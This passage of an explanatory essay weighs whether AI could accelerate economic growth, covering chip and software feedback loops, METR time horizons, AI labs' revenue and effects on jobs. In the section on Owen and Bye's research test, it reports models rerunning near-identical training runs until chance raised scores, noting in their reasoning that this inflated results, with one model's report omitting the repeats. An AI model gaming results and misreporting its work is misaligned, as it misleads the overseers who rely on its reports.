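Forethought describes three feedback loops and roughly estimates the probability that each could sustain accelerating progress alone, if no regulation or other human decision held it back. The estimate is about 50% for the software loop, in which AI writes better software. It is about 65% for the chip technology loop, in which AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. It is about 80% for the chip production loop, in which AI and robots also build the factories and make more chips.

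Forethought estimates that combining the loops raises the odds to about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three. The increases are modest because the loops could fail for the same reasons. For example, if extra intelligence did little to help research, all of them would be weaker.

The chip production loop has the highest probability because it rests on the simple argument about machines that build machines. It is also the slowest to start because it needs robots that don't exist yet. Forethought calls the note rough, and the note draws on mathematical work by two of the economists who later wrote the 2026 paper. The agreement between the note and the paper is therefore weaker support than if separate groups had reached it.

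Erdil and Barnett's essay for Epoch AI can be criticized for leaving out the chip technology loop. They grant that AI could speed up the supply of chips for experiments, but only if firms deployed it throughout the semiconductor supply chain and probably well beyond it. That is less true of designing chips than of building factories, because existing factories can make better chips, and a few companies could use AI for design long before most of the economy used it at all. By Davidson and colleagues' numbers, the kind of work Erdil and Barnett left out matters most for acceleration.

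AI already does some chip design. According to Huxiu, it is cutting the time to design a chip from 18–24 months to less than a year. OpenAI and Broadcom took about nine months to get the design of Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, ready for the factory. In August 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI chip that its AI system designed and checked in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood currently runs on a reprogrammable chip. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) describes Frostbite, a processor that delivered 4.59 times as much performance per watt as a simple existing type of core in tests before manufacture. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, it delivered 3.83 times as much.

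These examples show that AI can take over a good deal of chip design, but not that it has automated a fifth of hardware research as a whole. Hardware research also includes finding new ways to make chips, which produced much of the past progress. Better lithography machines and materials need physical trials, which AI can plan but can't yet carry out without people.

Chip research doesn't fully fit either view, because it improves AI's own inputs, as in the lab-first view, but mostly happens outside AI labs. Huxiu points out that real chip designs and the experience behind them mostly stay inside chip companies and are hard for other firms to copy. An AI lab would need those companies as customers or partners, and OpenAI is already developing a specialised model with Synopsys, which makes chip design software. Others want to do the chip and AI research in one company. Ricursive Intelligence's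 *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a lab that improves hardware, software and models together, and that trained its own language model to run its chip design platform.

### How much depends on the hardware estimate

The low thresholds come largely from the estimate of hardware's contribution. Forethought starts from a similar estimate of about 5, but points out that the progress attributed to people in this figure also required equipment and materials. If human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, the figure falls to about 3. The next table shows how this would change Davidson and colleagues' thresholds, and adds a pessimistic case in which hardware is no better than software.

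| Full contribution of hardware research | Automating all four kinds of work equally | Automating software and hardware research | Automating hardware research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13% | 17% | 20% |
| 3 | 18% | 25% | 33% |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% |

Forethought then doubles its figure to about 6, because better chips let a company train a more capable model as well as run more copies. It lowers the result to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first. It then makes a further, unquantified cut because experts think the current way of making chips is nearing physical limits. The history of Moore's Law can't show how steeply returns will fall near those limits. Still, the contribution would have to drop by four-fifths before hardware research became as weak as software research, so the ranking of the two is more certain than the 13% figure.

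### The time it takes to build things

A better chip design has no effect until a factory has made the chips and a company has installed them. The condition leaves out this delay, so it can show that growth would accelerate but not when. Ord's point about the minimum length of each round applies to chips too. If every new generation of chips took at least a year, at most six generations would fit into Davidson and colleagues' six years.

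The delay may be shorter than it sounds, because the world is adding chips so quickly. Total AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022, so half of it is less than seven months old. A new design used in most new chips would soon make up much of the total, even before old machines wore out.

That pace has depended on companies spending a growing share of their money on chips, which can't continue forever. Once the share stops growing, spending on chips can grow only as fast as the economy. Cunningham and colleagues list power, capital and broader economic growth among the things that could hold compute back. Growth in compute would then depend on the economic loop instead of investors' enthusiasm, and it would be slow at first because output grows by only a few per cent a year. Davidson and colleagues say that if the loops were only just above the threshold, it might take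 many decades for growth to run away. An economy in that state would look quite normal for a long time, so steady growth would be weak evidence that it was below the threshold.

### What happens when some tasks stay human

The greatest weakness of the 13% figure is that the base model has no bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, so each doubling of AI labour raises output by the same proportion, however scarce human labour becomes in the remaining tasks. They regard this as a simplification and think bottlenecks are important. In Benjamin Jones's (2025) model, how much AI speeds up any field of research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. Only the share of tasks appears in the condition.

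Suppose the elasticity is one half, as it was for the baker, and AI does a fifth of hardware research. At first, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.2%. If AI labour then grows tenfold while AI does the same fifth of the tasks, another 1% raises research effort by about 0.02%. Hardware's contribution to the condition falls from 1 to about 0.12, and growth stops accelerating.

Davidson and colleagues show that AI can avoid this if it keeps taking over new tasks fast enough. In the same example, AI would have to do 44% of the tasks by the time AI labour had grown tenfold, 71% by a hundredfold and 89% by a thousandfold, assuming that people could move freely to the remaining tasks. If computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, chips alone would increase AI labour tenfold in less than two years. AI's share of hardware research would therefore have to rise from a fifth to more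 than two-thirds in about four years.

That requirement is much harder to meet than 13%, and it is the one to compare with actual progress. It might be met in software research, where nearly all of the work happens on a computer, but that looks much less likely in chip factories and the wider economy unless capable robots arrive soon. Charles Jones's argument about weak links supports the same conclusion.

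*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* modifies an earlier growth model by Davidson so that some tasks always need people, because of regulation or because customers prefer a human. Even with these permanent bottlenecks, partial automation could bring double-digit growth for decades before the slowest-improving task sets the growth rate in the very long run.

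## Tests of whether AI can take over research before other work

How soon these loops start to matter depends on which work AI can take over first. Erdil and Barnett predicted in their essay for Epoch AI that AI would be able to do most ordinary jobs before it could do all of a researcher's job. In that case, a lab that could fully automate its research could also sell AI that could do most other work, and the public would already have lived through several waves of automation. If they are wrong, a lab could automate its research while most workplaces still ran much as they do now.

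### What a researcher's job involves

Erdil and Barnett tested whether research consists entirely of abstract reasoning, which AI models are already good at. They used O\*NET, a survey that breaks about 1,000 American occupations down into tasks, and looked at the 14 tasks it lists for medical scientists. They guessed that a person could do six of them with only words, logic and mathematics, including programming and writing reports: setting standard drug doses, teaching, writing articles, applying for grants, advising physicians and advising health departments. Only setting doses is among the five tasks ranked most important in O\*NET, where handling toxic materials safely ranks first.

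Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations into those that need only abstract reasoning, those that need complex work on a computer, and those that need somebody to be there in person. Much of the work fell outside the first group. They concluded that an AI able to do all the tasks would have to manage long projects, work with a team and handle equipment. An AI with those skills could do most routine jobs as well.

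These labels are good evidence that reasoning alone won't replace a medical scientist, but weaker evidence about the order in which jobs will be automated. Some labels could easily have been different. For example, Erdil and Barnett counted teaching laboratory procedures as abstract reasoning, but not planning a study of a disease. O\*NET's importance scores don't measure how long a task takes or how much a discovery depends on it. And Erdil and Barnett labelled only research jobs. To show that research will be automated late, they would also need to label the tasks of nurses, builders and shop workers, whose jobs involve at least as much physical work.

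The argument that AI won't take over research before other work is strongest for laboratory science. A robot that could prepare tissue samples could probably do a lot of warehouse work too. But AI researchers do nearly all of their work on a computer, so an AI could replace them without being able to do physical work.

### Why AI research might come early

Critics of the prediction have several reasons to expect AI research to be among the first computer jobs to be automated. The first AI systems that can replace a remote worker may be expensive to run, so firms would use them where they save the most money, and AI researchers earn very high salaries. Research also tolerates failure better than many jobs. One excellent idea can make up for a hundred bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to get nearly every operation right. An AI that was sometimes brilliant and often wrong might therefore be useful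 in research long before anyone trusted it with patients.

In many fields, the law already requires a person to do certain tasks, or probably will, but AI research is lightly regulated. AI companies also know this work better than any other. They have years of their own code and experiments to train models on, and they can decide for themselves what to automate first.

Most of these are reasons for a company to try to automate research first, but they don't make research easier to automate. The argument about failure also depends on somebody being able to pick out the good idea with little effort. AI researchers are highly paid, but there are few of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) puts the number of software engineering jobs in the United States at about 1.7 million, with median pay of $133,000. That comes to roughly $225 billion a year, about nine times the equivalent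 figure for writers. A company that cared only about sales would therefore teach its models to program early on, which would also give it a tool for AI research.

### Long tasks with checkable answers

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's latest results on programming ability. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon for a 50% success rate was about an hour in March 2025 and has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

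Models did much worse where the work needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is an ordinary part of AI research, so this failure bears directly on the prediction. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

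The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with allowance for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on METR's older set of tasks, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March thought that was much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though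 it comes from harder tasks.

A doubling doesn't always mean the same amount of progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range, so this casts more doubt on comparisons with the early years of the trend than on the recent doublings.

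All of this evidence concerns software. In February 2026 Epoch AI reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to between three and eight minutes. Many routine office jobs consist largely of this kind of work. On this evidence, AI learned to do some of the most skilled work in a research lab before it could reliably copy a document from one website to another, which counts against the view that ordinary jobs will be automated first.

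That gap may not last. Horizons for screen work were growing about as fast as those for software, and models have improved a good deal since. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test on the strategy game Slay the Spire, where a player must make long chains of decisions and click the right things. In six months the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

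### From an idea to a finished result

Carrying out a research project takes more than programming well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested the whole process by asking models to match a real discovery they had never seen. The discovery was a way to improve a language model after its main training by having it learn from its own earlier mistakes. Two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each received 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to beat. Without internet access, they had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

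Sol achieved at most 15% of the human researchers' improvement, after Owen and Bye adjusted for the extra training time its method needed and excluded gains that fell outside the task. It seems to have done this by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. Sol's report did not mention the repeats.

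The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 still failed to match the original paper, even though they had probably seen it in training. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. So the models struggled both to find the right idea and to make a known idea work.

The misleading reports matter almost as much as the low scores. The argument that research tolerates failure depends on an AI being able to try a hundred ideas cheaply, and it is much weaker if someone has to be paid to check every claimed success.

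But the test is hard to pass, because it compares the models with one published success. Many capable researchers given the same 3,000 hours would have found nothing either. A fairer comparison would give several human teams the same problem and budget. Results on a single technique are also weak evidence about a whole field.

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the cycle of research at an AI company. The tasks include watching a training run for signs of trouble and keeping a large cluster of chips working. In O\*NET itself, the closest occupation to AI researcher has only 15 tasks, which are too vague to be much use for tracking automation. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from zero to five. At two, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of it. At four, AI completes most of the task from a general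 request and a person supervises, and at five it needs little or no human help.

A list like this can show which parts of the job a rising test score doesn't cover. But the ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, and an average of them would be easy to misread. If 59 of 60 tasks were rated five, the average would be nearly perfect, but the lab would still need people for the last one. The average could also understate how close AI is to taking over, since some tasks exist only because people do the research. For example, AI systems that share information directly might never need to write one another memos.

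### Ordinary paid work

The prediction is about which work AI will take over first, so weak results in research support it only if AI is doing better at ordinary jobs. At first sight, it is doing better on OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on realistic tasks from many parts of the American economy. Hundreds of experts helped prepare the tasks. According to Epoch AI, by February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched experts in the relevant industries, and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably passed them.

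GDPval tests tidy, self-contained tasks rather than whole jobs, because a test has to be quick to run and grade. The same results on whole jobs would nearly settle the question in Erdil and Barnett's favour. In a real job, an employee often has to find out what the task is, track down a file nobody mentioned, and notice halfway through that the plan won't work. Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried three tasks from his own job that month, and the models failed all of them. One was moving a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT's agent copied the text successfully but made up the footnotes.

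Epoch AI has since turned this into a regular test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks, from graphic design to planning research. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would, and had one attempt at each task without help. The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had an average score of 65%. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and neither did the newer models Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

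The differences between tasks are more informative than the average. Mantell and Stewart report that the leading models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. This agrees with METR's findings. Models seem to do better when the goal is clear than when someone must first decide on the goal, and both research jobs and ordinary jobs include plenty of each kind of work. However, Epoch AI is a small research organisation, so its tasks provide little evidence about call centres or accounts departments, where much more of the work may be well defined.

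### Whether AI makes researchers faster

Tests of AI working alone leave out its effect on the people who use it. Controlled trials are the most reliable way to measure that effect, and the best known is one METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

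The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is now mainly of historical interest. The mistaken belief still matters because much of the evidence about faster research is self-reported, including the Anthropic survey behind the fourfold gain in the section on software loops. Trials have also become harder to run. In METR's follow-up study, many programmers did not want to do some of their work without AI, so the tasks they offered were no longer typical. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a search for other methods, such as automated analysis of coding agents' logs.

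METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company to assess its progress as a whole. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval from about 1.3 to three times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If that is right, AI had a large effect on research well before it could replace researchers. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the conclusion.

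Figures from inside other companies are less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents are speeding up the company's research and where they remain unreliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the length of task that models complete 80% of the time at about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one.

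Some of that gap comes from the comparison itself, because Naam infers the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anybody. But it is hard to attribute the whole factor of 33 to these problems. Real requests are often vague and depend on unwritten knowledge that people in the office share. An AI that can finish a clearly specified 27-hour project half the time may still be unreliable at real work that takes a person 15 minutes.

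### Research outside AI labs

Most science also needs physical experiments. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) uses the three factors from the last section to calculate how much AI could speed up a field. These are the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks are. He assumes that a laboratory divides a fixed budget among tasks as well as it can.

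Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, as it was for the baker. If AI makes some tasks free, and those tasks used to take a share x of the budget, then progress speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − x)²

The laboratory gains because it can spend the savings on the remaining tasks. In rich countries, about two-thirds of research spending goes on people and one-third on equipment, buildings and materials. Jones's examples in the table start from that split.

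| Work that becomes free | Share of budget | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines and materials do now | 1/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines and materials do now | 1/3 | 2.25 times |
| All of that and a quarter of researchers' tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All of that and nine-tenths of researchers' tasks | 14/15 | 225 times |

Taking over more tasks matters far more than getting better at the same ones. With this elasticity, AI would have to do about half of researchers' current tasks before a tenfold speed-up became possible, however well it did them.

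The formula can also turn Erdil and Barnett's count into a rough estimate of research speed. If AI did six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks perfectly and at no cost, and each task took an equal share of the scientist's pay, it would free two-sevenths of the budget. Medical research would then go 1.96 times as fast. An AI that reasoned perfectly but did no laboratory work might therefore double the pace of medical research, but people and equipment would still do most of the work.

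AI research has a different bottleneck, which is computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is only about a third of the cost of developing models. If AI did all of the researchers' work for free, the lab would still have to pay for computing, so the formula would give a speed-up of 2.25 times. This figure excludes the gains from research that makes the AI itself better or cheaper to run.

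The elasticity is again the weak point. Jones bases his value on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found bottlenecks in every field and a typical elasticity of about one half. That study looked at differences between the people on a team, so its result might not hold for machines. History offers some support for his value. Jones notes that his computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. Erdil and Barnett make a similar point about software libraries and laboratory equipment, which automated much research work without an explosion of discoveries.

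Jones expects the largest gains in fields where thinking makes up nearly all of the work, such as pure mathematics. The proofs of long-open problems that unreleased models produced in 2026 fit that expectation. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments, so he expects smaller gains there.

In fields like these, AI could come up with hypotheses faster than laboratories can test them, which would move the bottleneck to later stages such as testing and checking. A growing backlog of untested ideas could still be useful, because a biologist with 50 plausible ideas and time to test five can choose the best five, and may learn more than one who had only five. But choosing well takes judgement, the skill on which the models have done worst.

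### Parts of research and the whole job

Erdil and Barnett's prediction looks reasonable for laboratory science. An AI that could do everything a medical scientist does would need manual skill as well as judgement, and by then it could do most other jobs.

Managers and consultants also need many of the skills that models still lack for AI research, such as choosing a worthwhile question and reading an ambiguous result correctly. A model that acquired these skills could probably do most work on a computer, so full automation of AI research and of office work may well arrive close together. Automating physical work, which a large part of the workforce does, also requires robots. A lab could plausibly automate all of its own research while nurses, electricians and cooks were still doing their jobs.

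The prediction also covers only automation of the whole job, but whether growth accelerates depends on the share of tasks that AI has taken over. Programming was a large part of AI research, and AI has taken over much of it while most ordinary occupations have changed far less. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, automating that programming roughly doubled the pace of progress when the best models still could not reliably finish a research project by themselves.

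## What deployed AI earns and how much it changes output and jobs

By the autumn of 2026, customers were paying Anthropic and OpenAI at a combined rate of about $130 billion a year. This revenue comes from AI that falls short of AGI, but it partly tests the two views. Erdil and Barnett predicted in their Epoch AI essay that AI companies would earn more from ordinary work than from models built for scientists. They also claimed more broadly that wide use would add the most to output. Surveys and employment figures are less direct evidence on that claim.

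### Where the money comes from

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion and OpenAI about $10 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Each company's revenue had grown by nearly half in three months. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its cloud sales.

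Most of the money comes from businesses. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that they provided more than half of OpenAI's revenue that quarter. Before Anthropic had published its accounts, an analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* put the business share of its revenue at roughly 80%.

Published figures don't divide revenue neatly into programming, office work, consumer use and science, but programming seems to explain much of the recent growth. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) suggests that sales surged because coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, became good enough for much wider use in late 2025. Office workers who don't program bring in far less. Non-coding users of Anthropic's main business product average under $75 a month, according to the prospectus for its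 stock-market listing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026).

That is less than $900 a year. If employing one of these people costs $75,000 a year, the AI pays for itself by saving them half an hour a week. Firms are spending about what they would on a helpful tool, far less than they would pay for something that could replace the worker.

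Consumers pay even less per person. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and OpenAI earned a little under $5 billion a quarter from non-business customers. That comes to about $20 a year per user, though most presumably pay nothing.

Science accounts for very little reported revenue. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile written for investors, the company has no separately reported research revenue of commercial significance. One of Anthropic's own projects suggests why such revenue might stay small. In September 2026 the company reported that about 950 copies of Claude had searched biological datasets for 21 hours, using 210 million tokens, and helped to identify an enzyme system whose function is still under investigation. Even if every token were charged at $50 per million, the price of output from the Fable 5.1 model, an outside laboratory would have paid only $10,500 for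 the search. Anthropic's income from the search would not rise if the enzymes later led to a valuable drug.

Erdil and Barnett were right that science would earn AI companies little compared with other work, but less right about which work would earn a lot. They had mainly office work in mind, whereas the skill that has earned these companies the most so far is programming, which is also the skill closest to AI research.

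Use is spreading quickly among large firms. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to the end of September 2026, up from 950 a year earlier. These customers provided 74% of the company's revenue, and about 40 million smaller ones provided the rest. The five largest accounts brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If some of the five sell products built on Claude, the use of Claude is less concentrated than Anthropic's revenue.

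In those nine months, 79% of Anthropic's revenue came from charges based on how much work its models did, and the rest came from subscriptions. Usage-based charges are the closest thing so far to wages for copies of a model. A customer can spend more by giving the models more tasks, even if its number of staff stays the same.

The same accounts also give some support to the lab-first view. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Customers pay for ordinary work, but they want the newest model to do it, so a company that stopped its research might lose most of its sales to rivals within a year. The figure probably overstates this dependence, since many customers would have kept using an older model if Anthropic had not released a better one. The figure is also better evidence of competition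 than of value to society, because some of these sales may be the business stealing that Jones and Summers describe.

### What revenue leaves out

If a firm pays $2,000 for AI to do work that used to cost it $10,000, it saves $8,000, none of which goes to the AI company. The firm might keep the saving as profit, or competition might force it to lower its prices. The AI company's revenue can also be higher than the gain to its customer, as when a firm spends $2,000 on a trial that it abandons without having produced anything extra.

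Falling prices widen the gap between revenue and value. Anthropic told investors that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with the previous model. A customer who used to spend $100 could then get the same work for $60, so Anthropic would earn as much as before only if that customer gave it two-thirds more tasks. The company estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which means customers gained at least that much.

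Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors estimate it by asking people how much money they would accept to go without a service for a month. If ChatGPT's billion users would want an average of $10 a month, the service would be worth $120 billion a year to them, about six times what OpenAI earns from them.

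In a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $6.5 billion a year worldwide at the end of 2024, according to You and Bye. The surplus estimate is rough because it relies on people's answers about what a free service is worth to them, and few have ever had to put a price on one. But even a quarter of the estimate would be several times the two companies' revenue.

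This is a good reason to think that AI is worth more than its sales. It is a much weaker reason to think that AI has raised output, because national income leaves out most of the benefit people get from a free service. If a student understands calculus better after an evening with a chatbot, that benefit shows up in national income only if the student later earns more.

### How many people use AI, and what their employers notice

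The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use AI. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of them do, and more than 60% do in computing and publishing. The survey counts firms, so a small bakery counts as much as a bank, and a firm where one manager drafts letters with a chatbot may count the same as one that has rebuilt its whole accounts department around AI.

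Gallup surveys employees instead. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they used it every day. Daily use is the better guide to AI's effect on output. If AI made each daily user 10% more productive and did nothing for anyone else, national labour productivity would be 1.6% higher. Spread over three years, that would add about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. This would be a large gain by historical standards, but hard to detect, because growth can easily vary by more than that from year to year for other reasons.

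Company managers also report modest effects. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. But profit can miss savings that are passed on to customers. If every insurer in a city halves the cost of handling claims, they may all charge less and earn the same profit as before.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and co-authors, directly asked more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about productivity and employment, and about nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on either. This is the strongest survey evidence against large gains so far. But few firms measure their productivity closely, and an executive whose firm had gained 1% might reasonably report no change. The results also came out early in 2026, so many of the executives were describing a time before their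 firms had bought much AI. OpenAI and Anthropic began that year with combined annualized revenue of about $30 billion, less than a quarter of the autumn figure.

AI revenue is still only about 0.1% of the world economy. If each dollar of it brought customers five dollars of extra output, world output would be about 0.5% higher. Both optimists and pessimists should therefore expect growth statistics to look normal at this stage, so the statistics can't yet show which group is right.

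### Jobs

Employment is a poor test of AI's value because AI can raise output without anyone losing a job. People still follow employment figures closely, in part because AI that could do most office work ought to change those figures.

The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks how fast the mix of occupations has changed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and compares this with the pace of change when computers and the internet arrived. It found no discernible disruption in its first report, published in October 2025. This method would detect the collapse of a large occupation, but it is less sensitive to a hiring slowdown that affects many office jobs by a similar amount. It also can't show whether AI caused a change in the mix.

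The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US described a slowdown of that kind in November 2026. As Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs*, they found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

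AI may be one cause of the decline, but the timing makes it an unlikely explanation for how the decline started. At the beginning of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $2.1 billion a year, enough to pay the salaries of roughly 20,000 American office workers. Firms can't have replaced hundreds of thousands of people with a product they had hardly begun to buy. Interest rates had risen steeply by then, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Some employers may also have hired less because they expected AI to do the work later, which would not show up in AI sales.

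Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 for which companies gave AI as the reason. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off well over a million people in a typical month. The count could be too high, because companies cutting staff over weak sales might prefer to blame AI, or too low, because it misses companies that simply stop replacing people who leave. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above its trend. So far, the AI boom may have created more construction jobs than the number of office jobs companies say it has removed, though the people who lost jobs rarely got the new ones.

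To establish whether AI caused a change in output or jobs, researchers would have to compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times, for reasons unrelated to how well they were doing. They can't make that comparison with national totals.

The numbers are also small compared with the claims about AGI. The 1.5 million missing jobs are about 1% of American employment. If AI now did all that work and everyone affected found an equally productive job elsewhere, the country's effective labour would be 1% larger. At Erdil and Barnett's elasticity of 0.6, its output would be about 0.6% higher.

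### From a capable model to more output

Models do well on many tests of self-contained work, but employers notice little effect, partly because firms have to reorganise to use them. An insurer that wants AI to assess applications must connect it to old databases, rewrite its procedures and retrain its staff. Statisticians count the hours this takes as an input but mostly don't count the new procedures as output, so the insurer's measured productivity can fall before it rises.

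Reorganising work can save a lot of time. The accounting firm PwC reported cutting one underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. The insurer can still sell only as many policies as people want to buy, so the main gain is that its staff have time for other work. How much output rises depends on what they do with that time.

Rapid progress also creates extra work for customers. Anthropic's prospectus lists changing usage limits and the withdrawal of older models among the risks for customers. A bank that spent months testing a system for loan applications may have to test it again when the underlying model changes. If most spending moves to new models within six months, firms could have to retest often, and a cautious firm might wait before adopting AI.

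Checking the work may be a longer-lasting obstacle. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that as AI makes work cheap to produce, people's limited capacity to check it becomes the main constraint on growth. A simple case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, and checking the AI's version takes v hours. If the AI gets it right with probability a, and the person finds every failure and then does the task by hand, the person's average time is

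v + (1 − a) × h

The table uses a task that takes ten hours by hand.

| Chance that the AI gets it right | Hours if checking takes 1 | Hours if checking takes 3 | Hours if checking takes 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 80% | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 100% | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, checking an AI's attempt takes six, and the person redoes the task if the AI got it wrong. An AI that is right 60% of the time then saves nothing. One that is always right less than doubles the person's speed, because the firm still has to check its work unless it has some way of knowing that the AI is perfect. At 80% reliability, cutting the checking time from six hours to one saves an average of five hours per task, while making the AI flawless saves only two. Actual savings are somewhat smaller, because people miss mistakes, and some mistakes do far more damage than the loss of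 ten hours' work.

This would help explain why AI earns so much more from programming than from other work. A programmer can run automatic tests in minutes and learn a good deal about whether the code works. Nobody has an equivalent test for a contract or a marketing plan, so a lawyer or manager has to read it through, which may take nearly as long as writing it. Firms can have a second AI do the checking, and AI is likely to get better at this. A second AI helps least when both models tend to make the same mistakes, and someone still has to take responsibility if a client sues.

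Hiring fewer juniors could make the problem worse later. People learn to spot errors in accounts by preparing accounts themselves, usually as juniors. If firms have stopped hiring juniors because AI does their work, as the Burning Glass figures might suggest, they could be short of experienced checkers in ten years.

Tasks that AI can't yet do also limit total output, like the weak links Charles Jones describes. A model can draft a treatment plan in seconds, but the patient still waits for a scan, a nurse and a bed.

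### Delay or limit

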